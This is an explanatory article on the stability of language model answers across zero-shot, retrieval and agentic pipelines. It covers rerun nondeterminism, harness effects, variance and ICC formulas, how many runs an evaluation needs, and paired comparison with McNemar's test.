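# Stability of language model answers across zero-shot and agentic pipelines

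## Pipelines, answers and the kinds of stability

The stability of a language model's answers is the degree to which the same question keeps getting the same result, whether or not something around the model changes. Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software picks tokens one after another until there is an answer. Other software usually writes the instructions, decides when to stop, and extracts the final answer from the model's output. It may also look up documents or let the model run searches or code. The pipeline is everything between the question and the recorded answer except the model itself. The same model can get a question right in one pipeline and wrong in another.

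Researchers mostly test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, and report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. If a new pipeline corrects fifty wrong answers but gets fifty others wrong that were right before, accuracy stays the same even though a hundred results have changed.

### One question through four pipelines

MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, includes the question "What is the loudest animal on Earth?" The correct answer, according to the answer key, is the blue whale. Sheng and Lu (2026) use this question as an example in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* because one version of a model chose the blue whale and the next version chose the howler monkey.

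The simplest pipeline is zero-shot, in which the model gets only the question and instructions, with no examples, retrieval or tools. For a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each option. If the blue whale has a probability of 0.48 and the howler monkey 0.45 (invented figures), a slightly different instruction can reverse their order. If the gap is wide, the answer will stay the same under much larger changes.

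In the second pipeline, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It still receives only the question and instructions, but each sentence it writes becomes part of the text it continues. A model that starts with "the loudest land animal is the howler monkey" may go on to choose the wrong option, while one that starts with how far whale calls travel underwater may reject that option. Longer output may also reach a length limit before the answer appears. Sheng and Lu drop such cases, since a grader would mark them wrong for being cut short. Another risk is that the rule used to find the answer in the text may misread it. For incorrect responses, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, took the last option explicitly stated as the model's choice, and they concede that this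 rule can misread an ambiguous reply.

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds along with the question. A single retrieval pass does this once, before the model answers. The answer then also depends on the search query, the collection, the ranking and the number of passages that fit. A passage about loud land animals could lead a model to answer "howler monkey" even if it would have answered correctly without retrieval.

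In a shared-evidence pipeline, one fixed system retrieves evidence and writes a report on each question, and every model reads that report before answering. Farajiamiri and colleagues used a system that extracts the key concepts from a radiology question, searches the reference site Radiopaedia up to four times for each answer option, and summarises the evidence for and against each option. Across 34 models, the reports raised both agreement and the share of correct answers, but any mistake in a report reaches every model.

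In the fourth pipeline, which is agentic, the model works in a loop, choosing actions such as searches or tool calls and reading the results before it answers. Asked for the loudest animal, it might search for decibel figures, open a page, find that some measurements were taken in air and others in water, and search again. At the fifth step, its input contains the instructions, the tool descriptions, and as much of the earlier exchange as the software has kept. Two complete attempts, or runs, may start with different search queries and never read the same page. A run can also end in ways that a direct answer can't, such as when a tool breaks or the time limit is reached with no answer recorded.

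Experiments can keep the questions the same and vary only the pipeline. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* does this with 104 radiology questions and 25 models, comparing zero-shot answers, conventional online retrieval, and a multi-step procedure that alternates between retrieval and reasoning.

### The harness, and whose score it is

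The software that runs the loop around a model is the harness; some papers call it a scaffold. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define it formally as three procedures, C, U and T, acting on a state. The state s contains everything the system is keeping track of: the history so far, files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. At step t:

- C builds the context, cₜ = C(sₜ). It selects which instructions, tool descriptions and pieces of history the model receives.
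- The model produces an action aₜ, drawn from its response distribution π(· | cₜ).
- U executes the action, collects the observation oₜ (a search result, say, or an error message) and updates the state to sₜ₊₁.
- T decides whether to stop. The loop repeats for as long as T(sₜ) = 0.

The simpler pipelines fit the same scheme. In zero-shot answering, C passes on the question and instructions, U records the reply, and T stops after one step. A single retrieval pass is the same, except that C adds passages. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise treats a single model call as the degenerate case of an agent that may call the model once and takes no external action.

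*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) draws a similar boundary by listing what a harness must have during a task: a loop, a tool interface, context management, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. It distinguishes this from an evaluation harness, the software that scores the work afterwards. *When Agents Fail* (2026) likewise places the environment and the success criteria outside the harness. The distinction is useful in practice because correcting an answer key can change a score even if the agent stays the same.

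The formal definition also shows why an agent's score belongs to a model-harness pair. The model's only role in the loop is to choose aₜ, which it does from a context that C has built, without direct access to the state. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the model retains nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts back into the context. If C drops the page with the decibel figures, a model that is better at recalling text from its context still can't recover them. The grader scores what the whole loop produced, so a single score can't show how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the harness.

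Changing the harness can change a model's score substantially. Zhang and colleagues cite leaderboard results in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The two harnesses differ in many respects, so the 9.5-point difference can't be attributed to any one of them. In the controlled medical comparison by Wang and colleagues, however, the model alone accounted for more than half of the variance in scores, while the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter.

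### Four sources of change

When a question that had a correct answer yesterday gets a wrong one today, there are four things that may have happened.

An answer can change when the same pipeline is rerun with nothing altered. Most systems pick each token partly at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, reduces this variation but doesn't reliably remove it. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases. They attributed the differences to nondeterminism in the software serving the models.

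A second possibility is that the question's wording changed while its meaning did not. To separate the effect of rewording from that of rerunning, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and drew five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to two different wordings. Rewording produced more disagreement than rerunning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In an earlier study by the same group, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), rewording typically moved overall accuracy by only 0 to 5 points across 13 models, but it changed whether the answer was correct on up to 23% of questions.

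Answers can also change when a new model replaces the old one. Sheng and Lu call it a negative flip when the old model is right and the new one is wrong. They define the negative flip rate as the share of such cases among the questions the old model answered correctly, so if the old model got 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 10% means six broken answers. A new model can break some answers and still have a better average if it fixes more than it breaks. Sheng and Lu use only one answer per model, so some of the negative flips they count may be partly due to variation between reruns.

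The last source is a change to the pipeline, such as a different prompt, a retrieval step, new tools or another stopping rule. Switching on written reasoning is also a pipeline change, and it can change results on many individual questions while barely changing the average. When Faghih and colleagues turned on the built-in thinking mode in six sizes of the Qwen3 model, accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, fell by only 3.0 points on average. Yet the share of wordings answered correctly rose for 25% of the questions and fell for 32%.

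These sources are easy to mix up. Someone who compares last year's model in last year's harness with a new model in a new harness has changed both the model and the harness, and results also vary between reruns. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the tasks, the exact saved version of the model, the serving software, the context window, the time limit and the set of random seeds the same when they swap harnesses. Each harness keeps its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules, since those are part of what they want to compare.

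### Accuracy and stability

Accuracy measures how often answers are right, and stability measures how consistent they are across runs. Suppose a pipeline runs the question about the loudest animal ten times. If it returns the blue whale every time, it is stable and right. If it returns the howler monkey every time, it is just as stable but wrong, and more reruns won't reveal the error. If it returns each answer five times, it is unstable, and its success probability, the chance of a correct answer on a fresh run, is around one half.

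Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For a task with success rate p, they take the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, p(1 − p), divide it by its largest possible value, 0.25, and subtract the result from one. That simplifies to (2p − 1)², which they average over tasks. The first two cases both score 1 and the third scores 0, so the measure doesn't show whether a stable answer is correct. With only one run per task, p can only be 0 or 1, so every task scores 1 and the measure is uninformative. And because it counts only correctness, a model that switches between two wrong options also scores 1.

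The third case is harder to interpret when results are averaged. Suppose two systems both score 50% on a hundred questions. The first gets the same fifty right on every run, while the second has an even chance on every question. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Over five independent attempts per question, the first system gets half the questions right at least once, and the same half right all five times. The second gets about 97% right at least once (1 − 0.5⁵) and about 3% right every time (0.5⁵).

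Whether the erratic or the predictable system is better depends on the use. If a test suite or a person can easily catch failures, the erratic system with retries will solve nearly everything. If each answer goes straight into the next step of a process, the predictable system is safer, because its operator can learn which questions not to give it. Real models show milder versions of this trade-off. Faghih and colleagues compared Llama-3 8B with Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU across different wordings and found that their average success rates were within 0.1 points of each other. Llama-3 was 10.0 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed, and 9.3 points behind when one success was enough.

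### Relying on old scores

People who run these systems change them often. Farajiamiri and colleagues note that organisations switch providers, update model versions and send queries to different backends to save time or money or keep a service available. The test score that justified the original choice usually stays on record after these changes.

Developers can often replace a model by just editing its name in a configuration. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines this practice in pipelines where a model judges whether a document is relevant to a search query. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than version 3.1 did, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly. With a second prompt, the rate of such losses was much higher for nearly all the model families tested. The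 number of correct judgments lost when a model is replaced therefore depends partly on the rest of the pipeline.

The opposite case, a changed pipeline around the same models, occurred at Anthropic in March and April 2026. Users complained that Claude Code had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product; the API through which other software calls the models was unaffected. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made the clearing continue at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. In terms of the formal definition, C had started to leave out part of the history. On April 16,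 the company added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100.

Anthropic had tested that last instruction for several weeks and found no regressions in its evaluations. It later ran a broader set with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20. The three changes had reached different users on different dates, so the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither the company's internal use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

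## Measuring how much answers vary when nothing is changed

Suppose a zero-shot pipeline scores 70% on a benchmark and a retrieval pipeline scores 72%. If the zero-shot score often moves by two points between identical runs, the comparison is no evidence that retrieval had any effect. As Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, "One run is one draw." Anyone comparing pipelines therefore has to measure rerun variation first, meaning the differences between runs when the model, pipeline and question all stay the same.

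### Why temperature 0 is not enough

The most familiar cause of variation between answers to the same question is sampling, the random choice of each token. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this randomness by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. With most model services, answers still sometimes differ at temperature 0 because the token probabilities shift slightly from call to call.

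Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why answers vary when nothing is changed. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data, the results matched to the last bit, which is evidence against the common theory that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

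The lab attributes this variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order in which its low-level routines, called kernels, add numbers depends on the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the service. The resulting numerical differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

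To see how often this happens, the lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, which led up to Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used kernels that keep the same order of additions whatever the batch size, all thousand answers were identical. These kernels were slower. In a separate test, an improved version took 42 seconds to process a batch of requests that normally took 26.

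Later work has mostly tried to reduce this slowdown. The serving system SGLang soon added a deterministic mode, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *LLM-42* (2026) argues that deterministic kernels suit real services poorly, since a single request that needs determinism can force its whole batch to use the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) avoids special kernels by padding batches to controlled shapes. By November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues, in *Detent* (2026), had reduced the time per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into existing systems.

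Besides batching, answers can vary because servers save work by reusing earlier computations when a new prompt begins with text they have already processed. This matters most for agents, whose harness resends the whole growing conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect by running 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature 0, sending requests one at a time. With reuse off, a second pass reproduced every token in all ten configurations tested. With reuse on, between 8.8% and 77.5% of the tasks took a different course the second time, depending on the configuration. Most of the variation in the worst case came from a cache that the open-source server llama.cpp turns on by default. In a controlled test, 31 of 80 tasks differed with that cache on and one with it off. On school mathematics problems, reuse changed some answers from right to wrong and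 others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in accuracy.

Fully repeatable serving would help people find bugs, but estimating a success probability would still take several runs. A deterministic run produces one answer per question and doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. Fixing the seed, which makes the random draws repeat, doesn't cancel the noise in a comparison either. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls seed-fixing brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. It is also brittle when the pipeline changes. If retrieval adds text to the prompt, for example, the same draws no longer lead to the same tokens.

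### Tools and environments

An agent's answers also depend on things outside the model service. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the causes of variation by whether they enter through token sampling, the serving system, the construction of the context, the parsing of the model's output, or the responses of tools and environments. A seed controls only token sampling, so a web page can still change or a call can time out. To keep the other sources constant, an evaluator has to freeze or replay them, for example by recording search results once and returning the same ones on every run.

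Limits on computing resources are easy to overlook, but they can affect an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test that varied only the limits on processor and memory use, with the same Claude model, harness and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks throughout. In these tasks, agents work in a command-line environment. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under strict limits. Removing the limits reduced that to 0.5% and raised the success rate by 6 points. Raising the limits to about three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes, and scores stayed within noise. Beyond that, agents could use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages.

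Deliberately changing memory limits changes the pipeline, but on shared machines the available resources can also vary when no one changes the setup. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though they did not measure the effect formally. This is probably because the model service responds more slowly when it is busy. They recommend spreading runs across different times of day and several days. Terminal-Bench later adopted their method of setting limits, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

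A benchmark's tasks can change over months. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, point out that a benchmark's environment drifts as the outside software it depends on is updated. They found defects of various kinds in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. A baseline measured months earlier may therefore be a poor substitute for a new one, even when the model and harness are the same.

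### Sixty thousand attempts at coding tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest direct measurement of rerun variation in agents for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which an agent must change a code base so that automated tests pass. They tested three models (Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and the larger Devstral-2) with two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran each pair at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, which gave twelve configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories (full records of single attempts) in total.

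The table gives the mean score over ten passes and the standard deviation between passes, both in percentage points.

| Model and temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
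| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A single run of Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature could have scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. Papers often report improvements of two or three points between single passes, which may be due only to this run-to-run variation.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs. The spread was somewhat larger in four of them, but a standard deviation estimated from ten passes is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be chance. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's score barely changed.

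Bjarnason and colleagues then looked for the first token at which two attempts at the same task differ. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th and the 32nd, respectively. The median position was within the first 1% of the trajectory.

Such a split can decide whether an attempt succeeds, even when the first difference is small. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B twice tried to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, after which it planned to search for the class in one attempt and to check the source code in the other. In the first attempt, it searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the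 task. This example doesn't show how often a split changes the outcome. Many trajectories that split early still end with the same verdict, or the scores would vary far more than they do.

Agents differ in how much their results vary between identical runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each at low reasoning effort. It got full credit on 42 tasks in every run and on six in none, so only two varied. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately tested a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, on 32 scenarios, and half of them passed in some of the five runs and failed in others. A model varies most on tasks near the limit of what it can do, so results on the same benchmark can vary widely for one model and very little for another.

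### Asking again and reordering

Direct answers to multiple-choice questions also vary when nothing is changed, and without a baseline this variation can be mistaken for the effect of a change, such as reordering the options. Models are well known to sometimes choose a different option when the order changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested three closed models on MMLU questions with the options in four different orders, asking for a one-letter reply, and repeated one of the orders unchanged.

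GPT-6.1 Sol changed its chosen option in 1.7% of cases when the question was repeated and in 1.6% after reordering. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its choice clearly more often after reordering (21.0%) than after repetition (16.8%). Across all four orders, 34.2% of Luna's answers changed at least once, and without the repeated call a reader would probably attribute all of those changes to the ordering.

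To keep the comparison fair, Ok and colleagues compare pairs of calls with pairs of calls, because four calls have more chances to disagree than two. Their result doesn't carry over to every harmless-looking change. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording usually changes more results than rerunning. The baseline is needed for each model and each kind of change.

### The standard deviation of a score

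The run-to-run variation of a score follows from the success probabilities of its questions. Let a benchmark have n questions, and let pᵢ be the success probability of question i. The result Xᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the results are independent of one another, the variance of their sum is the sum of these variances. The score is that sum divided by n, which divides the standard deviation by n as well:

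SD(score) = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

If a pipeline always passes 300 of 500 tasks, never passes 100 and passes the other 100 half the time, its mean score is (300 + 50)/500 = 70%. A task passed with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of tasks passed. This is 0 for the 400 tasks whose result never changes and 0.25 for each of the other 100, for a total of 25. The standard deviation is √25 = 5 tasks, or 1.0 percentage point. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.0, or 1.4 points, because both runs vary. Two runs of the same pipeline will differ by more than 2.8 points about one time in twenty.

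The textbook formula √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n), which needs only the mean score p̄, gives 2.05 points for the same example, which is too large because the formula treats every task as having a 70% chance of success. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar case from real data, in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second. Over all eight attempts, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. The variation within tasks implies a standard deviation of 1.01 points for a session's score, while the textbook formula gives 1.75.

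The pᵢ are unknown in advance, but two runs are enough for a first estimate of the standard deviation. Two runs disagree on question i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so if D questions flip between them, D/2 estimates the sum under the square root, and the standard deviation is about √(D/2)/n. In the worked example, about 50 tasks would flip, which gives √25/500, or 1.0 point again. This method uses the question-level results, which Wang recommends over taking the standard deviation of a few total scores.

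The formula fails if results within a run depend on one another. An overloaded server can make many tasks time out together, which makes total scores vary more than the formula predicts. An evaluator with several runs can check for this by comparing the formula's standard deviation with the one computed directly from the runs' total scores. The two coding-agent sessions differed by only 0.8 of the predicted standard deviation, which shows no sign of a shared disturbance, but one pair of sessions is a weak test.

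### Variation between questions and within them

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, describes how the variation in results divides between two sources. Questions differ in difficulty, which gives a between-question variance σ_b², and repeated runs on the same question differ, which gives a within-question variance σ_w². For right-or-wrong results, σ_w² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Then

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

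The ICC is 1 if some questions are always answered correctly and the rest always incorrectly, and 0 if all questions have the same success probability. In the worked example, σ_b² is 0.16 and σ_w² is 0.05, so the ICC is 0.76. The two variances add up to 0.21, which is p̄(1 − p̄). The textbook formula gave a larger answer because it uses this total, which includes the differences between questions.

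In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) with 64 runs per question on two benchmarks: GAIA, whose questions require tools and several steps, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. On GAIA's hardest level, with web search, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret this as a gain in both accuracy and consistency.

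Their own figures don't support the second part. The published between-question variances imply a within-question variance (σ_w²) of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5. On the 26 questions of that level, a single run's score would have a standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 for GPT-5. GPT-4o had a low ICC because it failed nearly every question, so its results differed little between questions. A higher ICC can therefore go with noisier scores, and it is safer to report σ_w² as well, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. Their within-question variance includes timeouts, which they counted as wrong answers, and any inconsistency in the model that graded the answers.

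Estimates from few runs are also too high. GPT-4o's estimated ICC on GAIA's easiest level was 0.65 with two runs per question and 0.56 with 64. When each question's average comes from only two runs, the averages differ partly by chance, and the calculation treats those chance differences as differences in difficulty. The estimate settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest.

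### How many runs, and when to add questions instead

Averaging T runs of each question divides the standard deviation σ of the score by √T. The difference between two pipelines with T runs each then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/T). By the usual convention, an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For this, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 of those standard deviations, which gives the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use:

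T ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

With the worked example's σ of 1.0 point, detecting a 2-point difference takes 4 runs per pipeline, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 16. With a σ of 1.5 points, the median in the SWE-bench experiment, these rise to 9 and 36. Halving the difference always quadruples the number of runs. The number also depends strongly on σ, and for a 1-point difference it ranges from 8 at the lowest standard deviation in that experiment to 51 at the highest. σ is therefore worth estimating from a few runs before deciding how many to do in total. One run of each pipeline is generally enough to detect a 10-point difference.

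Repeated runs on one fixed set of questions can't show whether the result would hold on other questions of the same kind. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning them would always reproduce the 2-point gap, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse it.

When the benchmark stands for a wider population of questions, the variance of a pipeline's score has two parts:

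Var(score) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Running each question more times shrinks only the second part, while adding questions shrinks both. In the worked example, one run of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.05 points. Running each task ten times lowers it only to 1.82. Using the same 5,000 runs on 5,000 different tasks lowers it to 0.65. For a fixed number of runs, the best way to estimate one pipeline's accuracy is to use as many questions as possible and repeat them only when there are no more to add.

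Repeated runs often help more when two pipelines are being compared. If both answer the same questions and the analysis pairs their results, a question that is hard for both no longer adds noise. σ_b² then reflects only how much the gap between the pipelines varies from question to question. In most of the benchmarks Wang examined, this variation was smaller than the rerun noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the standard error from this variation on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the rerun error, so averaging 36 runs would cut the total error to about a quarter of its single-run value. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

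The gap between zero-shot and agentic pipelines may vary more from question to question than the gap between two versions of one model, since retrieval can correct some answers and spoil others. That would leave more variance that repeated runs can't remove. A pilot with a few runs of both pipelines on the same questions estimates both the variance within questions and how much the gap varies across them. More runs will help if most of the variance is within questions, but the money is better spent on new questions if the gap varies widely.

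## Comparing two pipelines question by question

To find out which answers change between two pipelines, an evaluator has to give both the same questions and compare their answers one question at a time.

### Setting up a paired comparison

Both pipelines should receive the same questions, with the same options in the same order, and use the same saved version of the model and the same scoring. Matching task names don't guarantee this. In one experiment Jarmak designed, two systems were to work on tasks with the same names, but one would use a transformed copy of a code repository and the other the original. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the tasks were different.

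The record also has to link the two results for each question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept results for 5,000 problem instances under each condition but did not link them across conditions. This made a paired test impossible, and the paper describes its claim of equal accuracy as only suggestive.

The comparison needs a rule for missing answers before the first run, because agents sometimes run out of time or steps. Dropping unfinished questions would remove many of the agent's failures from the comparison. It is safer to count a failure as a wrong answer if a user would also experience it, and to repeat only calls that failed for outside reasons, such as a lost connection. *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) counts a run as a failure if its form-filling agent takes 55 steps without finishing. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) accepted "UNKNOWN" as a reply and repeated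 only missing or failed calls.

The filter that extracts the final answer can matter more than the pipeline. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applied two extraction filters to the same outputs from one model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 23.2% with the first filter and 56.6% with the second.

A grader can favour one pipeline even when it applies the same rule to both. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, tested agents with and without "skills", written procedures that an agent can consult. On one spreadsheet task, the agent solved the problem both times, but with skills it used a function that the grading software could not compute. The grader scored that solution 0 out of 9 cells, although a full spreadsheet program computed all nine values correctly. Tank and Nama traced 32 of the 243 apparent losses on that benchmark to this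 fault. Reading a sample of the flipped answers is a good way to catch such errors.

### The table of right and wrong answers

Suppose a model answers 200 questions zero-shot and then again with retrieval, with these invented results:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right zero-shot | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Wrong zero-shot | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

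Accuracy rises from 85% to 86% with retrieval, a net gain of 2 questions. Retrieval changes 22 answers from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, so correctness changes on 42 questions, or 21% of the benchmark.

The two accuracy scores alone would allow anywhere from 2 to 58 flips. There would be 58 if the pipelines never got the same question wrong. Pipelines with accuracies nearer 50% have more room for flips, so comparing flip rates between pairs of pipelines with very different accuracies is misleading. Ok and colleagues found that flip rates after reordering the options were lower where accuracy was higher, even when they measured accuracy on other questions.

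A small net change often combines many gains with many losses. Tank and Nama compared 18 combinations of skill library, agent and benchmark with the same agent without skills. In total, adding skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. Every library made the agent fail at least two tasks that it had solved without the library. With one library, the agent gained 45 of 392 spreadsheet tasks and lost 41, which raised its success rate by one percentage point.

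Singh found the same pattern in public results for compressed models, which store their numbers with fewer digits to save memory. The compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those, the two models got different questions right.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. It leaves out the questions with the same result in both pipelines. If retrieval had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test computes the probability that this many fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed flips. With b losses and c gains, where b is the smaller number, this is

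p-value = 2 × Σₖ₌₀ᵇ C(b + c, k) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ

capped at 1, where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the b + c flips. In the example, 42 fair coins would split 20 to 22 or more unevenly 88% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.88, and the test gives no evidence that retrieval changed accuracy.

The same net gain is weaker evidence when it comes from more flips. A net gain of six questions has a p-value of 0.03 if it comes from six gains and no losses, but 0.44 if it comes from 24 gains and 18 losses. With 42 flips, the split has to reach 28 to 14 before the p-value falls below 0.05, which is a difference of 7 points on this benchmark.

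The test works with one run per pipeline. If a question's success probability is p zero-shot and q with retrieval, the chance of a gain is q(1 − p) and the chance of a loss is p(1 − q). The difference is q − p, so rerun variation adds equally to gains and losses when p = q. This variation makes the test less sensitive without favouring either pipeline.

The test assumes that the questions flip independently, so a shared failure such as a search outage can make the p-value too small. Running many tests also produces some small p-values by chance. Of Tank and Nama's 18 comparisons, five had p-values below 0.05, but only three remained significant after correction for the number of tests. All three involved the same model and harness on one benchmark.

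The test only compares the number of gains with the number of losses, so a high p-value doesn't mean that the pipelines give the same answers. For example, 2,000 gains and 2,000 losses would give a p-value of 1. The test also can't show whether retrieval caused the 42 flips or whether they would have happened anyway.

### Subtracting the flips that reruns produce

Some results flip between runs even when the pipeline stays the same. Arora and Liu evaluated each of two unchanged agents three times on 180 cases. The standard deviation of the score was below 0.01, but 19 cases changed result for the first agent and 24 for the second. A case that changes over three runs differs in exactly two of the three pairs of runs, so two runs disagreed, on average, on about 7% of cases for the first agent and 9% for the second.

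To correct for this, take one question with success probabilities p and q and assume that all runs are independent. A zero-shot run and a retrieval run disagree if exactly one is right, which has the probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two zero-shot runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two retrieval runs with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

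Subtracting this average from the disagreement between the pipelines leaves

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

For example, if retrieval lowers the success probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the pipelines disagree 42% of the time. Zero-shot reruns disagree 18% of the time and retrieval reruns 48%, for an average of 33%. The difference between 42% and 33% is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 drop in success probability.

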